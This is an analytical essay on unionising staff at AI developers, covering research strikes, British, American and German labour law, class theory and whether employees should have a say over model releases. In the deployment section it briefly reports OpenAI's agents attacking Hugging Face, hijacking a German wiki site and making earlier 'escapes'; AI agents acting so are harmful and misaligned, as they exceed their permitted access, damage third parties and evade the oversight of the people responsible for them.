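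A union might still be able to negotiate some protection for employees who refuse military work by treating that protection as a question of pay. In the Jet2 judgment, the court said that pay can include an element for performance and that a union may negotiate over how the employer assesses it. A union could therefore ask Google to promise that nobody will lose pay or a bonus for turning down a military project. No court appears to have ruled on such a clause, and it would protect only people whose managers had let them refuse.

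Bargaining over working hours may affect safety more than it affects the military contracts. A union could demand limits on overtime in the weeks before a model's release, or extra pay for it. Either would make a rushed launch slower or more expensive, and Google would not have to accept that the union has a say over testing. The DeepMind organisers do not seem to have asked for these measures.

Google could also attend every meeting and reject every proposal. The Jet2 judges stressed that a duty to negotiate about a proposal does not require a company to agree to it. Recognition would, however, give staff elected representatives whom management has to meet. According to Unite's guide for Google staff, the company would also consult the union about redundancies, transfers of staff to another employer, and health and safety.

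### What a research strike would withhold

A union can threaten to stop work if it cannot persuade management. Computer Weekly reported that DeepMind staff have considered a "research strike", in which they would refuse work likely to bring significant improvements to core products such as Gemini. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a DeepMind developer said members would discuss this if Google ignored them in negotiations. Because the strike would cover only improvements, Gemini would keep running and staff could still test it for dangerous behaviour.

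A strike at a car factory stops production on the first day. A research strike might do Google almost no harm for a week or two and a great deal after several months, if a rival's model pulled ahead. But Google has other researchers in California who could take over some of the work. Both the strikers and Google would also find it hard to tell who was taking part, because a researcher can have a good idea and keep it quiet without anyone knowing.

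Sofia Liguori, who helped organise the union before she resigned, has argued for a complete stoppage rather than only a halt to research. AI systems need continuous maintenance, she told Steinhorn, and their developers "cannot afford strikes". If she is right, a complete stoppage would hurt Google much sooner than a research halt, though it would also affect the people who use its products. "We should have gone on strike this year", she said in an interview quoted in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

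The supporters Steinhorn interviewed think the London staff have unusual leverage, because their skills are scarce and newcomers take time to train. Steinhorn also reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that the company worries about people leaving. All of this comes from people who want the union to succeed. Automation may also weaken the staff's position.

### Can staff lawfully strike over a customer?

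Employees who strike usually break their contracts, and a union that calls a strike could be liable for the employer's losses. Oxford University Press' *Additional chapter* on trade unions explains that Parliament protects the union only if it is pursuing a "trade dispute". The union does not need recognition to call a lawful strike, but it must ballot its members first.

Part V of the 1992 Act (*Industrial action*) defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, dismissals, discipline or the allocation of work. This list is longer than the one for imposed bargaining, so DeepMind staff might be able to strike lawfully for a right to refuse projects, even though Google would not have to negotiate over it.

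A strike to make Google drop a military customer would probably be unlawful in the UK. In the closest precedent, from 1977, a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from sending the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested the answer might have been different if the union had first asked for a contract term letting its members refuse such work. But in a 1982 shipping case, Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute by insisting that the employer write the demand into staff contracts. Parliament tightened the test the same year; until then, a dispute only had to be "connected with" employment matters.

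Judges therefore look for the main purpose of a strike. In September 1998 a judge stopped a series of strikes that, in his view, had "a wholly political flavour", according to a case summary by the barristers' chambers Old Square Chambers. The union lost its appeal, though for a different reason. Google's lawyers would have plenty of material for a similar argument. For example, Chadfield has said publicly that DeepMind staff are in a strong position to demand that Google "stop circling the ethical drain of military-industrial contracts".

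A dispute over events abroad counts as a trade dispute in Britain only if its outcome is likely to affect the strikers' own jobs. The Israeli military's use of Google's technology would not be enough by itself, but an order to a London engineer to adapt Gemini for that military might be.

If a court found no trade dispute, it could order the union to call off the strike, and those who stayed out would lose most of their protection against dismissal. Since 18 February 2026, dismissing someone for taking part in a lawful, official strike has been automatically unfair however long the strike lasts, according to *Trade unions*, a summary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell. The protection used to end after 12 weeks. It doesn't guarantee pay, and a company can refuse to pay people who offer to do only part of their job. Participants in a research strike could therefore lose their whole salary even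 if they kept doing all their other work.

Publicity avoids these legal obstacles. Google began to retreat from its lifelong ban on criticism nine days after Liguori described it on the BBC. This took no ballot, strike or recognised union. Employees told Steinhorn that the bad press may also have made management more cautious towards the organisers. But Google lost very little by retreating from the ban, and it would lose far more by giving up a defence contract.

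### The case for talking to staff directly

Google says it values "constructive and direct dialogue" with employees, and the argument for dealing with staff directly has some force in a research laboratory. A manager can settle one researcher's complaint in an afternoon, whereas bargaining under the standard British procedure normally happens once a year. Top researchers also negotiate their own pay, often in shares, and may not want a union to do it for them.

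Management also told staff early on that unions were not democratic, according to the employees Steinhorn interviewed. Steinhorn thinks the argument failed because a union exists to speak for everyone involved. That does not fully answer the objection, since in the hypothetical ballot above, 280 people choose a representative for all 1,200, including those who voted no. A better reply is that everyone in the group can vote on the union, which they could not all do when the company decided to sign the Pentagon contract.

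Opponents of the union at DeepMind have said almost nothing in public, and Google has not said how many there are. Some may support military work. Others may dislike having a union take positions on Gaza in their name. There are probably more ordinary doubts too, judging by the questions Unite chose to answer for Google staff in its earlier campaign. These covered whether everyone in the same role would get the same pay, whether the union would expect people to strike and become unpopular, and whether they could still take a problem straight to their manager.

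Direct dialogue has a poor record on the military contracts. The developer who spoke to The National said that hundreds of people had signed petitions and raised the subject at staff meetings, but got only "non-answers" from the communications team. Alex Turner's proposal for contract limits was still awaiting evaluation when Google signed with the Pentagon. But even a legally recognised union would have no right to an answer on those contracts unless Google agreed to add the subject to the talks.

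Google does deal with unions on its own terms. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reports that another union, Prospect, announced an agreement on 2 November that lets it speak to Google's staff across Britain. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reports that new rules on union access to workplaces had taken effect a few days earlier. The agreement gives Prospect a chance to recruit but no right to bargain.

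### A longer list in the United States

If most employees in a group support a union, American law requires their employer to bargain with it over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". These terms include discipline, safety at work and many rules about assignments, so an American union could probably make Google discuss a right to refuse projects.

A union could not make Google bargain over whether to keep a customer. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), a company that cleaned a nursing home ended the contract after a dispute over its fee and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on staff but not over the decision itself. In 1964, the Court had required a manufacturer to bargain over replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees who did the same jobs in the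 same plant, because that decision was mainly about labour costs. A decision to sell Gemini to the Pentagon looks much more like the nursing home case, since it is about which customers to serve.

| Demand | Must Google negotiate with a union recognised by law in Britain? | Could British staff lawfully strike for it? | Would Google have to negotiate with a majority union in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
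| Higher pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No loss of pay for refusing a project | Perhaps | Probably | Probably |
| A right to refuse projects | Probably not | Perhaps | Probably |
| An independent ethics body | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Probably not |
| An end to military contracts | No | Probably not | No |

Most of Google's American staff have no union that the company must bargain with. The Alphabet Workers Union, which started in January 2021, accepts employees and contractors throughout the company but represents only a small minority of them. According to the labour law blog The Law of Work, an employer can lawfully ignore a minority union but cannot dismiss people for joining one. The union was able to reach its one agreement with Accenture, for 25 contract workers, because the workers had won an election.

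Elsewhere the union has to rely on persuasion and pressure. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Union Busting Myths* tells staff that change may take only "the 10 emails it takes to move the needle", and cites the end of Project Maven as proof that workers can influence Google. But Google dropped Maven in 2018, before the union existed, so the case is at least as good evidence that staff can win without a union as it is of what a union might add.

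Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of American workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% in other work, and attributes part of the gap to high pay and stock options. The DeepMind organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy their campaign. One of them told Steinhorn that American colleagues worry more about AI wiping out humanity than about military contracts, and that this might be enough to start a union movement. Such a movement would face the same legal problem, because a demand for six more months of testing is about the product, and an American employer could decline to discuss it.

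### Works councils in Germany

In Germany, employees can elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent staff, without winning recognition for a union. On some subjects, including the timing of work and software that can monitor employees, the employer needs the council's consent, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides cannot agree. A council at a German AI developer could hold up a system for tracking researchers' messages, but it could not stop a defence contract. In companies with more than 100 permanent staff, managers must inform an employee committee about the company's economic plans but do not need its approval. The council may not call a strike.

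Employees of large German companies have a second route through the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. In companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, staff representatives hold half the seats. Shareholders still win tied votes because the chair, whom they can choose, gets a second vote. But employee representatives can question executives about a contract and vote on who runs the company, which is more than union recognition would give staff at DeepMind.

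German courts have also gone some way towards a right to refuse projects. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court heard the case of researchers at a drug company who refused to work on a nausea treatment because a company document had mentioned its market potential in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take a genuine conflict of conscience into account when it assigns work, but may still dismiss the employee if it has no other suitable work to offer. A drug company can move a researcher to another medicine, but an AI developer that sells one general-purpose model to both hospitals and armies might have much less work that an objector could accept.

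## Are AI researchers workers, managers or owners?

American labour law protects most employees of AI companies when they organise, but not supervisors or independent contractors. Owning shares, even $10 million worth, does not change a researcher's status under the law. Sociologists who study class, however, sort people by what they own, whom they direct and what they know, partly to predict which side they will take in a dispute.

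### Ownership, function and control

Karl Marx defined capitalists as those who own the means of production (the machines, buildings and materials a business needs) and workers as those who sell their labour to capitalists. Erik Olin Wright (2004), in *Foundations of a Neo-Marxist Class Analysis*, adds that a capitalist must also hire people to run the machines, direct their work and keep the profit.

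Marx classed people by whether they own the means of production, which at an AI developer are mainly chips, data centres and trained models. Researchers use these every day but own them only through shares, if at all. By Marx's test, nearly everyone except the founders and big investors is a worker, including people who earn a hundred times as much as a data labeller in Nairobi.

Barbara and John Ehrenreich (1976), in *The professional-managerial class*, thought that such a broad category hid a real conflict. They placed managers, teachers, engineers and scientists in a separate class of "salaried mental workers who do not own the means of production". They saw its main function as maintaining capitalist culture and class relations. They estimated that it included 20% to 25% of Americans, compared with 65% to 70% in the working class and 1% to 2% in the ruling class. They included engineers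 because companies in the early twentieth century had used engineering to take skill and control away from craft workers.

Some AI work fits that history closely. Researchers turn labellers' judgements into reward models, which then take over most of the scoring. Programmers of automatic machine tools did much the same to skilled lathe operators. *Tech workers as producers of technology in digital capitalism* (Gnisa, 2025) takes this example from older research on engineers.

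Wright allowed that one person can hold a "contradictory" class position. A manager, for example, can hire and fire like an owner but cannot sell the factory and can lose the job. *A General Framework for the Analysis of Class Structure* (Wright, 1984) separates three assets: capital, control over how other people's work fits together, and scarce skill. Someone with a scarce skill can earn a "rent", meaning pay above what it cost to acquire the skill. Wright was unsure about this third asset because the relation between experts and non-experts is less clear than the one between employers and employees.

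Wright also borrowed a test of exploitation from John Roemer. A group is exploited if leaving the economy with an equal share per head of society's productive property would make it better off and everyone else worse off. A Nairobi labeller would gain from such a division, while an Anthropic employee with the average holding at the company's listing, about $44 million, would lose almost all of it. Roemer's test therefore classes this employee as an owner, although Marx's classes the same person as a worker. Wright holds that an employee with shares occupies two class positions at once.

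Other writers insist that engineers are workers, however well companies pay them. The French theorist André Gorz argued in 1964 that technicians and researchers were discovering that they were "wage earners like the others", because employers valued their work only if it soon made a profit. By the 1970s Gorz had changed his mind and saw a deep class divide between engineers and production workers. Petcoff and Tarnoff (2021), in *Tech Workers at Every Level Can Organize to Build Power*, take a middle position, accepting that many technology workers identify with management but arguing that what their jobs have in common with other people's gives them a reason to organise.

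### Five people at AI companies

None of these theories was designed for AI developers, so the predictions below are inferences from them.

| | Marx's ownership test | The Ehrenreichs | Wright |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data worker on a short contract** | Worker; opposes management | Working class; opposes management and distrusts its engineers | No capital, authority or scarce skill; opposes management |
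| **Junior engineer whose visa depends on the job** | Worker; opposes management | Professional-managerial class; may oppose the owners, but seldom alongside data workers | Some skill, few shares; depends on the chance of promotion |
| **Safety researcher with large unsold equity** | Worker; opposes management | Professional-managerial class; as above | Scarce skill and a stake in the profits; could go either way |
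| **Team lead who assigns computing power** | Worker; opposes management | Professional-managerial class; closer to the owners | Authority without ownership; leans towards management |
| **Chief scientist** | Owner if the stake and the command are large enough, otherwise a worker | On the border of the ruling class; sides with the owners | Plenty of all three assets; sides with management |

The theories agree about the data worker, but the Ehrenreichs held that members of a class also share an education and a way of life, and some labellers have degrees, which complicates their classification. These labellers resemble the indebted graduates on little more than the minimum wage whom the Ehrenreichs described decades later in *Death of a Yuppie Dream*.

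The junior engineer's visa gets little attention in any of the theories, although it may matter more than anything else in that row. Wright's framework can account for it, because he treats the freedom to sell one's own labour as an asset, which feudal lords partly took from serfs by forbidding them to leave the land. A work visa is far milder, but it also makes leaving an employer harder.

Wright also takes career prospects into account, so a junior employee who expects to become a manager already has some of a manager's interests. The blog Pluralistic argues that such expectations have shrunk. Engineers once hoped to found a company that would beat their employer, then to found a start-up their employer would buy, then to keep a comfortable job, until Google dismissed 12,000 people six months after a share buyback that could have paid their salaries for 27 years. This is a fair description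 of Google in 2023 but not of Anthropic in November 2026, when its stock market listing made most of the staff millionaires on paper.

A team lead at an AI developer decides which experiments get chips, the resource these companies are shortest of. The lead therefore has an owner's power over the means of production without owning them, and the owners can take that power back. Wright observed that companies pay senior managers enough to tie their interests to those of the owners. For team leads, this may work only as long as they have chips to assign. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI after his team ran short of them.

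Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then signed the letter for Altman's return, although a chief scientist should be the easiest to predict. His stake in OpenAI could explain why he signed the letter, but not why he cast a vote that put that stake at risk.

Older studies of engineers support Wright's finer distinctions. Gnisa describes research in the German car and machine-tool industries in the 1970s. Technicians low in the hierarchy feared job cuts and wanted joint representation with other workers, while research and development engineers preferred to rely on individual performance. At the British Aerospace site in Bristol that built Concorde, design engineers in separate offices tended to look down on manual skill, while programmers who talked to machine operators every day respected it.

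AI researchers might be expected to feel little solidarity with labellers, whom they seldom meet and who work for another company on another continent. The evidence mostly supports this, since petitions at AI developers have concerned weapons, surveillance and the pace of research, and hardly ever data workers' pay. Google's 2018 walkout was a partial exception. Tarnoff's *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* reports that contractors joined employees in fifty cities, but the protest was about sexual harassment, which could affect both groups in the same offices.

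### Power from position and power from numbers

Opposing management is different from having the power to make it listen. In *Understanding Class*, Wright (2015) distinguishes structural power, which people have because of their place in the economy, from associational power, which they gain by forming unions, parties or similar bodies.

In *Forces of Labor*, Beverly Silver (2003) divides structural power into two kinds. Marketplace bargaining power comes from scarce skills, low unemployment or an income that does not depend on wages. Workplace bargaining power comes from holding a position where a small stoppage halts much other work. Workers on one stretch of an assembly line can stop the whole line, and railway workers can stop factories that keep no stock of parts.

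Safety researchers have plenty of marketplace power because their skills are scarce. Large equity holdings could add to it, but only after the researchers have sold their shares. Their workplace power is weaker. If safety tests must finish before a release, the people who run them could in principle delay it, but executives can accept incomplete results or change the rule. Engineers who keep a chatbot running probably have more workplace power than famous researchers, since users notice an outage within minutes.

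A junior engineer without citizenship may have the same skills as colleagues who are citizens but be unable to use those skills as leverage. A data worker has little of either kind of structural power, because a contractor can easily replace a labeller and a developer can replace the contractor. The Kenyan moderators' union has given some of these workers a little associational power, but it has not secured an agreement so far.

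High pay helps explain why researchers have so much structural power and so little organisation. Wright discusses "efficiency wages", pay above the market rate that companies offer when they cannot easily check how hard someone is working. Research fits this description because nobody can tell from outside whether a scientist is thinking hard about the right problem. The extra pay reflects the researcher's power, but it also makes losing the job more costly. Third Bit's *Control and Alternatives* argues that well-paid staff therefore have less to gain from collective bargaining and more to lose from a conflict with their employer.

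Organising has its own drawbacks. The American organisers whom Kapoor and colleagues interviewed reported burnout and feared that their plans would leak to management. They restricted access to their discussions and avoided company-owned technology to prevent leaks, but strict security made it harder to reach colleagues and win their trust. A whistleblower avoids this problem by acting alone, but bears all the risk.

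Staff at AI developers have combined the two kinds of power with full effect only once, when nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave in November 2023. That association lasted a few days and had Microsoft's help. No comparable association has formed over a safety measure. The DeepMind union is an attempt to build a more durable one.

### If agents do the research

Researchers' leverage depends largely on their scarcity, which AI may reduce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents' success rate was 79% in monitoring training runs but 25% in writing the code that serves models. These percentages cover only tasks that staff chose to give the agents, so they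 do not mean that agents do nearly half of OpenAI's research.

Still, a strike gives researchers little leverage if AI agents can do their work. Gnisa cites a prediction by the researcher James Steinhoff that data scientists would lose their privileged position as universities trained more of them and AI tools took over building models. Staff at DeepMind told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that researchers too are replaceable. Wright expected skilled employees to move closer to other workers once employers break up and simplify their jobs. If he was right, researchers will be most willing to organise when they have the least bargaining power, which is a reason to unionise sooner.

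They could act earlier by supporting people whose jobs are already disappearing. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, use a mathematical model to explain why they often don't. In the model, a movement to limit automation and a movement to expand it fight a series of contests. Each movement divides its strength equally among its parts, and the chance of winning a contest depends on the relative strength of the two parts that meet. The loser of each contest falls back by one part, and a movement with no parts left is defeated.

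Suppose the movement for automation is twice as strong as its opponents and has two equal parts. If the opponents unite, they are as strong as each part and win half the contests. They have to get two wins ahead before they fall one behind, which gives them a 33% chance of winning overall. If they split into current and future victims of automation, each half wins only a third of its contests, and the overall chance drops to 20%.

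Joining forces has a cost, such as a damaged career. A future victim gains by joining if

(q₁ − q₀) × b/(eʳ − 1) > c

where q₁ and q₀ are the chances of winning with and without unity, b is the yearly benefit of winning, r is the rate at which the person discounts the future, and c is the cost of joining. Take an invented benefit of $20,000 a year and a cost of $10,000. For someone who discounts the future by about 10% a year (eʳ − 1 = 0.1), victory is worth $200,000 and unity adds about $26,700 to the expected gain, so joining pays. For someone much less patient (eʳ − 1 = 0.5), victory is worth $40,000 and unity adds only about $5,300. This person stays out.

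Park and Tegmark also allow b to be negative, for people who would lose if their own side won. They do not apply this to researchers' shares, but it fits them well. A researcher whose equity rises in value as AI replaces other people's labour might lose money from any limit on automation, and would then have no financial reason to join the side seeking that limit, even if joining required no sacrifice.

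The opposing argument is that automation makes the remaining experts harder to replace. Silver's account of mass production offers a historical parallel. When mass production spread in the early twentieth century, observers were sure it would destroy the labour movement, because it made craft workers' skills obsolete and let employers hire people with no industrial experience. Workers did lose marketplace power, but the assembly line gave them workplace power, because a few well-placed activists could stop a plant. American car workers used this power in the 1930s. Observers came to see mass production as a source of strength for workers only after the car workers' unions had won.

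Something similar could happen in AI research if the work runs in sequence. If a project has ten steps, each of which needs the one before, and agents can do nine of them, whoever does the tenth can stop the whole project. If the steps are independent, that person can hold up only a tenth of the work. OpenAI's figures suggest that such a bottleneck is more likely in the code that serves models than in the monitoring of training runs. The median OpenAI researcher also used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, so a researcher who walks out may leave a lot of expensive computing with no one to direct it.

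The comparison with car workers has limits. Car plants kept their vulnerable points for decades, but AI agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, so a bottleneck in AI research may not last long enough to organise around. The assembly line also brought thousands of people together in one place, whereas automated research might leave only a few dozen experts, whose pay demands a company could afford to meet. Each expert might gain bargaining power over salary and computing resources, while the staff as a whole might lose the ability to stop a release.

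### Does the mission explain more than class?

Many people at AI developers would consider it irrelevant whether they are workers, managers or owners. They joined to make AI safe or useful, and when they object, they usually talk about catastrophe, war or surveillance. Gnisa notes that workplace conflicts are normally about wages and conditions, whereas recent movements of technology workers have questioned the purpose of the work. Reis cites Gideon Kunda's study of a technology company, which portrays employees as individuals with their own values who must navigate a culture the company presses on them.

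People in the same class position behave differently. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his equity to keep the right to criticise OpenAI, while other departing employees signed that right away. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and Evan Hubinger stayed, although both were alarmed about AI. No publicly known difference in capital, authority or skill explains either contrast. The Ehrenreichs warned that class stops being a useful idea when people expect it to predict what every individual will do.

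Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff at Anthropic are more worried than junior ones also counts against a simple class theory, in which people with more shares and authority should play down the danger. But worrying about AI does not put staff in opposition to management when the chief executive shares their worry. One DeepMind employee described Anthropic's staff to Steinhorn as "Dario-pilled", meaning devoted to Dario Amodei and his mission. The employee added that some Anthropic staff were nevertheless interested in organising, partly because they disliked a company structure that would centralise power. People who believe in a company's mission can therefore either support management or protest, and belief is no better than equity at predicting which they will do.

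Conviction and financial interest are especially hard to separate at Anthropic, because an employee who thinks the company must stay ahead for humanity's sake also gets richer if it does. Google's military contracts are a better test, because shareholding employees who object to the contracts are acting against their financial interest. The letter against classified work shows that conviction can outweigh a small financial interest, but very few employees took the much more costly step of resigning.

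Progressive politics alone does not seem to move many technology workers to act. RealClearBooks' *The Revolution Will Not Be Digitized* (2026) reviews the sociologist Robert Dorschel's study of technology workers, who are mostly progressive even though their high pay and education ought to make them content with things as they are. According to another review, The Jackpot's *The Social Codes and Class Identity of Tech Workers*, Dorschel found very little evidence that they act effectively on these ideals.

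Class is a much better explanation of what happens to people after they object. Alex Turner got a hearing from senior people at Google, while Kenyan labellers had to petition parliament. The labellers also lost income when their work for OpenAI ended, whereas an engineer who left Google could expect other offers, a difference that neither group's beliefs explain.

Surveys do not settle the matter. In the British survey that Belfield cited, the people in AI who had left companies over harmful products may have had stronger convictions than other technology workers, or they may just have found it easier to get another job. In the early 1980s Wright tested his own theory by asking Americans and Swedes about their property, authority and skills, and scoring them from −6 to +6 on six questions, such as whether the law should ban companies from replacing strikers. Nobody appears to have published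 anything like it for the staff of AI developers. Such a survey would also need a question about how dangerous they think AI is. If, among people who fear AI equally, those with larger shareholdings were less willing to oppose management, that would support Wright's theory. If willingness depended on fear of AI and not on shareholdings, that would support the mission as the explanation.

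## Should employees have a say over deployment?

Whether AI researchers object out of conviction or self-interest does not settle whether a company should have to heed them. The usual argument that it should runs like this:

1. Staff learn of a model's dangers before anyone else does.
2. Executives gain from releasing the model.
3. Outside regulators cannot yet see enough to step in.
4. So staff need some power to delay a release or refuse to work on it.

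### How well do the premises hold?

Staff run the tests, so they usually see a model's faults first, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. But they may see a warning sign without understanding it, as OpenAI staff did with the agents' message board in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its mission, reports that the company realised its models had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

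Staff know much less about harm caused by customers. A DeepMind researcher cannot see how Gemini is used on a classified network, and a journalist may find out how an army uses a model before the developer does.

Executives gain from most releases but lose from a bad one. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests raised safety concerns, even though the model had an improvement that customers would have liked. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it was less likely than before to abandon hard tasks. This one case shows only that executives do not always put the gains from a release first.

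Regulators know more about AI companies than they used to, but still not much. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. California now requires a published safety framework, but the one OpenAI wrote to comply mainly covers released models and includes models used internally only in some cases. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki site, and according to Nolan, the company knew for months but said nothing until independent researchers revealed the hijacking. California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission are now investigating, but the damage had already been done when they started.

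Even if all three premises were entirely true, they would show only that someone other than the executives should be able to stop a release. That could be a regulator or a board committee, with staff supplying the information.

### Four rights and four arguments

People who want staff to have "a say" may mean that staff should have a right to be heard, to refuse to take part themselves, to disclose what they know, or to block a decision, and each of these rights needs its own argument.

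A right to be heard means that management has to consider an objection and answer it. The argument for it is that staff know things executives may not, so executives will decide better if they listen to the person who ran the test, even if they then overrule that person. But a company can listen carefully, disagree and still expect the researcher to do the work.

The argument for a right to refuse is about conscience. Making an engineer build a weapon against their conscience is a serious imposition, even if they know nothing that the executives don't or are wrong about what the product will do. The company can often avoid this by reassigning them. The right to refuse doesn't give the engineer a claim over what other people do, just as a doctor who declines to perform an abortion on grounds of conscience may not publish the patient's records or stop colleagues from performing it.

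Employees are justified in disclosing safety concerns because executives have an interest in releasing the model and regulators can see little of what happens inside the company. The employee does not have to be right, as long as the possible danger is serious enough to warrant an independent check. Whoever does the check can judge the information, so the employee needs no power over the release.

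Defenders of a right to block must also show that staff would prevent more harm with it than they cause. In a hypothetical example, a developer plans 100 releases, 5 of them dangerous, and a staff panel objects to 4 of the dangerous models and 19 of the safe ones. If the panel can veto releases, the company avoids 4 accidents but loses 19 good products, so the veto is worth having only if the damage from an accident is more than 4.75 times the value of a good product. If an objection only delays a release while others investigate, and each delay reduces a good product's value by a tenth, the threshold falls to 0.475 times that value. A power to delay is therefore much easier to justify, provided that the investigators can identify the dangerous models before the delay ends.

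In practice, the right to refuse work can be hard to separate from the right to block it. In 2018, nine respected engineers at Google refused to build an air gap and came close to blocking the work.

### The case against a staff veto

AI researchers are unelected and unrepresentative of the public. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers often come from very different groups and places from the people AI harms most. A researcher in San Francisco who delays a medical model is making a decision for patients without consulting them. Someone who raises this objection can accept all three premises and still deny that knowledge gives anyone the authority to decide. Staff can reply that executives are unelected too. That is a fair reply to Google, but it is weaker against the Pentagon, whose leaders answer to an elected president. A better answer is to let staff delay a decision until someone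 with more authority has reviewed it.

Staff also disagree with one another. If people with the same test results reach opposite conclusions, learning of a danger first does not tell them what to do about it. Employees can also get a safeguard removed. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) recounts that Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in 2019 and closed it about a week later, after staff petitioned against disputed members. Disagreement is a good reason to require a vote and written arguments from both sides before anyone delays a release, but it does not justify denying a personal right of refusal, since an engineer can refuse without colleagues' agreement.

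Equity is a harder problem. The argument rests on executives gaining from a release, but staff who hold shares gain too. OpenAI's staff had a share sale at stake when they sided with the chief executive in 2023. A staff vote on a release could easily become a shareholders' vote. The best remedy is to give the decision to a few people and deal with their financial interest directly. For example, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety decisions, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But a rule about motives is hard to enforce, so requiring the decision-makers to sell their shares would be more reliable.

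Disclosure can also be dangerous, because a description of a security hole helps attackers and a leaked model design helps rivals, some of them abroad. Financial Express reported that OpenAI's research leaders, defending the dismissal of three safety researchers, wrote that they could not do their work without a high degree of trust. A leak can do harm even if regulators know little about what happens inside AI companies. Bommasani and colleagues draw a workable distinction between general facts about a risk, which can usually be public, and details of a specific weakness, which should go first to the people who can fix it. Commercial secrets can go to a government that is able to protect them. Employees will sometimes misjudge which kind of information they hold, which is another reason for the law to name the recipients.

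Finally, employees who can stop a release can demand something in return for allowing it. If an army depends on the model, they gain leverage over a government as well as the company. Someone could accept the arguments about executives' motives and what regulators can't see, and still fear this more. But a few researchers who are hard to replace already have such leverage, because they can threaten to leave at any time and for any reason. Alex Turner's campaign at Google relied on that threat. A formal power to stop releases can at least come with a deadline, a duty to give reasons and a way to overrule it. Researchers could still threaten to leave, though, so the company would face both kinds of pressure.

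### Who would hold the power?

| Arrangement | Who holds the power | What they see | How a company can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right of refusal** | Each employee, over their own work | Their own project, often without its final use | Give the work to someone else |
| **Employee seats on the board** | Directors whom staff elect | Board papers, mostly from management | Outvote them |
| **Safety committee with a veto** | A few directors | What the company reports and what they think to ask for | Tell them late or not at all |
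| **Outside assessors** | Nobody, unless a contract makes their findings binding | What the company lets them see | Restrict their access or what they publish |
| **Turner's review body** | Seven senior staff, who mostly advise | Contract terms, with limits on classified details | Overrule it in writing |

Fortune reported that the DeepMind organisers' demands include an individual right to refuse projects. This right protects the employee but does little for anyone the product might harm, unless many employees refuse at once. It also works poorly for general-purpose models, because an engineer who makes Gemini better at reading maps helps every customer who uses it for that, including any whose projects the engineer would refuse.

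German employees elect directors at large companies, but none of the leading American AI developers appears to reserve a board seat for staff. A researcher on the board would know which test results to ask for. But directors normally owe the company confidentiality, so the researcher could not tell colleagues what the board had heard. The other directors could also outvote the researcher.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can keep functioning when a safety committee can veto its releases. Its Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors and not employees, can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Kolter testified in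 the Musk lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

The committee's weakness is its limited information. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that these part-time directors have any staff of their own, or that anyone told them about the agents' earlier escapes. The employees who do have this information sit on the Safety Advisory Group or report to it, and executives can overrule that group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers, recommended ending that power. This would give staff a real veto, but the company's leaders would still choose the group's members every year and would have a new reason to choose people who will agree with them.

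Outside assessors have a better claim to independence. Bommasani and colleagues add that outsiders are far more numerous and varied than any company's own testers, which helps them find what insiders miss. But they need people inside the company to guide them, and OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who had done this for METR, may make others afraid to help, which would limit what assessors learn.

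A company can also ignore outside advisers. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. A contract can make an outside board's decisions binding. Meta, for example, is bound by its outside board's decisions on which posts stay on Facebook. Schuett and colleagues doubt that many companies would agree to this, and think it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to give an internal board legally binding powers.

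### Turner's review body

Turner later published a general version of the 25-page proposal to Google, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It sets two limits on government customers. A human must control each use of force, and nobody may use the AI to profile people from bulk data unless those people are already under individual investigation. There are exceptions, including one for missile defence. A review body checks contracts against both limits.

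The body has seven seats. At least four go to people from AI research or development, two to staff who work on defence or public-sector deployment, and one to someone from outside AI research, such as a lawyer. The chief scientist appoints the members, normally for two years. Members spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews and have four or more full-time assistants. Those from the public-sector side do not review their own teams' contracts.

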